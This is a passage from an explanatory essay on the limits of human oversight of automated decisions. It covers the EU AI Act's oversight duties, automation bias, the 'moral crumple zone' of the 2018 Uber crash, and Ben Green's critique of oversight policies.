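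Article 22 already applies. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

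Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The Act explicitly requires the system's provider, who controls the interface, to help overseers stay aware of the bias. The employer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how carefully people review. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read to include a similar duty.

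They also warn that providers may try to meet the duty by just adding a notice to the manual, and argue that the law should require measures that work. Experts could check afterwards whether reviewers were paying attention by examining when they made their decisions, since a run of 30-second approvals would be easy to spot. However, reviewers who are anxious to prove their independence may overrule correct recommendations.

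### Blame without control

A reviewer with 30 seconds per case has little control over the outcome but may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and its makers.

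A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates her point. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent about the automation. The driver neglected a real duty, but people are known to perform that duty badly, and Uber had designed the job.

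In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to use and by shifting responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff.

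Holding reviewers responsible for outcomes may make them more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier list this kind of accountability among the factors that psychologists think affect automation bias. But accountability can't give reviewers more time or the information they lack, so it's most likely to help those who already have enough of both.

Another reply is that some reviewers have real control. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks every action himself when an agent touches live systems. He told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". Holding him responsible seems fair because, unlike a recruiter with a quota of 120 applications an hour, he chooses what to delegate and how closely to look.

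Having no reviewer could also be worse, since a rejected applicant would then have nobody to appeal to. Green's proposal partly meets this concern by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review. The institution that designed the process would then be responsible. An employer could apply the same standard by planting known errors and measuring how many its recruiters catch in the time it allows them.
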